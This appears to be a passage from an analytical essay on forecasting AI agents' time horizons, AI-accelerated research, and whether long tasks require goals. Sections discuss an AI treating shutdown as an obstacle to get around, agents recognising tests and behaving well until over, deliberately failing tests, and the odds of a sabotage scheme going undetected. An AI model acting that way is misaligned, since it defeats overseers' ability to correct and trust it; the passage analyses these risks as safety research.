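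In November, METR reported a time horizon of one work week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of the range she gave in January. Her median was clearly too low. The March guess is still unresolved. If 40 hours was right for September and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be around 80 hours at the end of December. METR's measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that from 100 hours.

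Cotra went wrong mainly by relying on the average pace since 2019, although progress had been faster in the previous two years. In her review, she also said she thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. The same model can therefore have very different horizons, depending on how much of the plan comes with the task.

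### Three ways to continue the curve

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. The table shows when it would reach a work month (167 hours) and a work year (2,000 hours) under three assumptions. In the second row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Growth from September 2026 | Work month | Work year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
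| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Doubles every 7 months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025 | Late 2027 | Around the start of 2030 |

The first two curves reach a horizon of one work month less than two weeks apart, so nobody could tell them apart by then. But they diverge later. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. An infinite horizon means that making a task longer no longer pushes the AI's success rate below half, though the AI can still fail.

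A forecast of steady exponential growth assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last and that developers' efforts keep growing at the same pace. In the simplest model of accumulating errors, doubling the length of task an agent can finish means halving its error rate, so the error rate would have to halve every 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian found that real doublings are not equally hard. The overall trend still stayed fairly smooth.

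For growth to be faster than exponential, later doublings have to be easier. They might be, partly because long projects can be divided up. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to split, and a project that would take one person years nearly always has milestones and separate parts. If long projects could be divided completely, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks they probably can't be, because people on a large project benefit from understanding how it fits together. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months.

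The way agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer weakly supports this view. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so if an agent's success rate falls no faster than a person's, there may be no task length at which the person overtakes it. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that newer models' success curves have been getting flatter and that Claude Opus 4.5's roughly matched the human one. But the trend across companies became statistically significant only with that model, and the commenter prefers to extrapolate the horizon itself.

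AI could also speed up the research that improves AI. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

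Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computation and better methods, so if the growth in computation hasn't changed, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

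If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In the same model, however, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up discovery only tenfold unless computation for experiments also grows. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's public horizon chart doesn't yet show the pace doubling, although a trend fitted over several years would be slow to show it.

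Those who expect a slowdown think growth has been fast since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning, the training that rewards correct results. It started as a small share of their total computation, so they could increase it tenfold and then tenfold again, but they can't keep doing that once the share is large. Some forecasters expected the pace to fall back to seven months per doubling in 2026 or 2027, though it hadn't by November. Growth could still slow if the next doublings depend on tasks where feedback is slow and training examples are few.

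Forecasts based on all three curves have a poor record on specifics. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, included a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In tdo's forum discussion of GPT-5, another user called the model's 25-minute 80% horizon strong evidence against the curve. He was right about 2025, since even Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour in February 2026. But Cotra's more cautious forecast for 2026 soon proved too low.

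A forecast that extrapolates a trend also needs a threshold for the trend to reach, and forecasters disagree about where to set it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists leaving out the threshold among 14 common mistakes. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the 80% horizon an AI would need before it could take over all of a leading company's programming. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

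Measurement errors shift the date too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, which would shift the date by a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling. If Naam is right that OpenAI's internal horizon is only a thirty-third of what METR's chart implies, the delay is 18 months, or longer if the gap keeps growing, as he says it did between June and October. Whether growth continues therefore matters much more than the size of today's horizon, because if it does continue, even very large disagreements about that horizon change the forecast by only a year or two.

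### Why people got so much further than apes

Forecasters who expect sudden progress often point to human evolution. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that a modest change in the brain produced a species that can land on the moon. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees', so most of the difference probably lies in how they work. Evolution also did not seem to need ten times as long for each new improvement. He reasons that if blind selection could achieve this, an AI that deliberately improves its own design should achieve much more.

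He argues partly from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, evolution would have favored using less energy, and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

But this doesn't show why more thinking helped. A larger brain is more useful to an animal that can learn hundreds of techniques from its neighbours than to one that has to discover everything alone. In *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation, Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor disagree about how much of humanity's power comes from intelligence itself. Baumann gives most of the credit to tools and knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years. He points out that a single person without technology rules the Earth no more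 than a lion does. Gloor replies that a lion couldn't use the tools anyway. He thinks tools multiply the advantage of being clever, and that even a superintelligence might achieve nothing in the Stone Age.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in a 2018 essay on how fast AI might take off. He argued that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build up technology, so they were much worse at it than they could have been. When that ability began to matter in our ancestors, it improved quickly. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful in every way they can, so they are less likely to miss such a large, easy gain.

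The experiments in earlier sections suggest that human causal chains get most of their length from stored solutions. People looked about five moves ahead in a board game, and some crows may look two tool uses ahead. A move and a tool use aren't comparable steps, but the gap between five and two is small compared with the gap between a hooked twig and a jet engine. People can build jet engines because others have already worked out how to make the steel, the fuel and the bearings.

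Better storage of procedures helps only if the animal can learn them. Kanzi needed thousands of trials to learn an order of three shapes, and an animal that learns so slowly could hardly learn the steps for making a spear. Yudkowsky thinks that even if people could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, the animals would probably never understand linear algebra. Most plausibly, some mental change let humans learn and pass on long procedures, which then grew over many generations without much further change in planning depth.

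If deeper planning made the difference, a fairly small improvement in a model's silent reasoning could suddenly let it do many new tasks. GPT-6 Astra would be a model to watch, since it can follow a chain of facts about two links longer than its predecessor could. If storage made the difference, language models have already had much of the benefit, because they start with a large part of what people have written down. Further gains would come from agents that keep and share their own solutions, as the Claude agents did with their proved theorems. Progress would then be fastest where a machine can check a solution before storing it, and slower where the knowledge isn't written down or using it requires a body, two obstacles that Baumann mentions.

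But gains from storage needn't be slow. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein that can pass complete skills to one another, and suggests that people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge. The first 1% may have brought most of the benefit, but Yudkowsky counters that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have had enormous effects.

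He also expects machines to benefit from what he calls serial causal depth, the number of events that can happen one after another. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 times as many steps in a day. Still, computers had this advantage for decades without being able to plan a business, because someone has to know which steps to carry out. Language models now supply some of that knowledge when they write a program and use it to do the exact work.

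### Do long tasks require goals?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks success on long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are more or less the same thing. Long real-world projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and an AI that switched to a new target at each one would rarely finish. An AI that does finish must keep finding ways back to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", without claiming that the AI feels anything.

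His second claim is that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but it produced people who want good food and friends, and who later invented contraception. An AI trained on difficult long tasks might similarly end up with a messy mix of aims that happened to work in training. Its developers' attempt to switch it off would then be one more obstacle of the kind it had become very good at getting around. Soares acknowledges that he offers even less argument for this claim than for the first.

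The first claim is hard to deny because it is close to a definition. A chess program "wants" checkmate in Soares's sense, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. But it doesn't resist when someone closes the window, because it chooses moves based only on the board. An agent could repair a program just as persistently and still treat an instruction to stop as part of the job. The danger therefore depends on how much of the world the agent takes into account and what it counts as success, and a long time horizon doesn't determine either. Soares could reply that the most valuable projects, such as running a company, force an agent to take much more of the world into account.

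Something outside the model can also keep a long project on track. Tests did this for the forgetful agents that wrote the C compiler, and a person could have redirected the whole project by changing those tests. Agents whose own aims last a few hours can therefore complete long projects, but this works only while people control the tests and understand what the agents are building.

Today's agents also aren't always good at dealing with obstacles. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks, but in handling the empty answers in Epoch AI's test, it missed a simple problem that it could have fixed. The link Soares describes probably gets stronger as tasks get longer and messier, but so far it is weak.

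Limited reliability gives some protection against an AI with harmful aims. An agent that breaks a program can usually repair it and try again, but an agent caught sabotaging people's work may not get a second chance. If a scheme takes 300 steps and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the agent has about a 5% chance of finishing undetected. The 50% horizon is therefore too generous a measure for such a scheme. The protection is weaker if thousands of copies can each try, or if the scheme is short, as deliberately failing a test might be.

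### A proposal to regulate long-term planning

In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and three co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Science* that governments regulate "long-term planning agents" separately from other AI. They define these as programs designed to make plans and to favor those predicted to serve a goal better over a long period. They are mainly concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning, which might get the most reward over the years by taking control of whatever delivers it and keeping people from interfering.

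Cohen and his co-authors doubt that testing could make a sufficiently capable agent of this kind safe. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. They therefore want governments to ban developers from building the most capable long-term planning agents, and to monitor and control the resources needed to build them.

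The proposal concerns how far into the future an agent plans, which METR's figures don't measure. An agent that completes a 40-hour programming task in three hours may plan for nothing beyond passing the final test. Another agent might do only small jobs, such as setting a shop's prices each morning, but choose every price to maximise profit over ten years. Only the second would clearly be a long-term planner, even if its 50% time horizon on METR's chart were much shorter. A regulator that used the chart to identify long-term planners would restrict the first agent instead of the second.

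The word "designed" could cause problems too. A rule that covered only agents with an explicit planning component would miss any that learned to look ahead in training, as the chess and Sokoban networks did. A rule that covered any agent whose training rewards results that come much later would be safer, but it would also cover a lot of harmless software.

A regulator would then have to work out whether a trained agent plans for the long term. Researchers had the same problem with the ravens, which may have been acting on learned values instead of planning. The difference matters for safety because a planner, unlike an agent that repeats what it was rewarded for, can find a new way to prevent its own shutdown. The best evidence would come from changing the situation, as in the animal experiments. For example, researchers could tell the agent in a simulation that its project will end tomorrow,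 and see whether it stops preparing for next year.

Companies would also resist the rule, because long-term planning is a large part of what they want to automate. They might try to comply by dividing a ten-year strategy among agents that each plan only one day ahead. That would help if people checked each agent's work and decided what came next, but if another program divided up the strategy, that program would be the long-term planner.

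### From 20 exact steps to a month of work

Confusion between different kinds of length can ruin a forecast even when every number in it is correct. Suppose someone had read Guo and colleagues' experiments on rearranging lists and reasoned as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 solves half of the puzzles that need 27 exact steps.
2. A month-long project takes a person about 167 hours. At one action a minute, that makes about 10,000 actions.
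3. The chance of getting them all right is 0.5 raised to the power 10,000/27, a decimal with more than a hundred zeros before the first other digit.
4. Language models are therefore nowhere near being able to run a month-long project.

The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for a shorter task. It implies that Claude Opus 4.5 should complete a task of 5.3 hours, or 318 actions, about once in 3,500 attempts, whereas METR estimated that the model would succeed in one of every two.

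The arithmetic is correct, and the exact number of actions per hour hardly matters. The error is in step 3, which treats every slip as final. That was true of the puzzles, where the model got no feedback and only a perfectly ordered list counted. In a software project, an agent can run the program, see that it crashes and correct the line, so success depends on the rate of unrepaired errors. An agent that slips as often as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the puzzles would have to repair all but about one in 370 slips to have an even chance of completing 10,000 actions. That is demanding, but a good set of automatic tests might make it possible, and many slips do no harm.

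The puzzle tests also excluded help from other programs, which solved the puzzles almost instantly. The reasoning also assumes that one agent has to do the whole month's work in one unbroken sequence. Suppose the project divides into four one-week tasks, and a newer agent has a 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is only 6%. If a reliable test shows whether each week's work is good, and the agent gets up to three independent attempts at each task, the chance rises to 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would lie between 6% and 59%.

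Success at one long task doesn't show that a model can plan well at others, either. A language model completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi without an error, but its prompt contained the method and it started afresh for every move. We can infer very little from this about whether it could decide what a company should sell.

There are better reasons to doubt that an agent can run a particular month-long project. The agent may have to come to understand something new, as the lidar designer did, or divide the work before it knows how the parts will affect each other. A forecaster should also ask how soon a bad decision will show and whether anyone can reverse it. When an agent writes a program to convert old files to a new format, a test can reveal mistakes within minutes, and the agent can go back to the original files. An agent opening a restaurant might not find out that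 it chose the wrong street until months after signing the lease.
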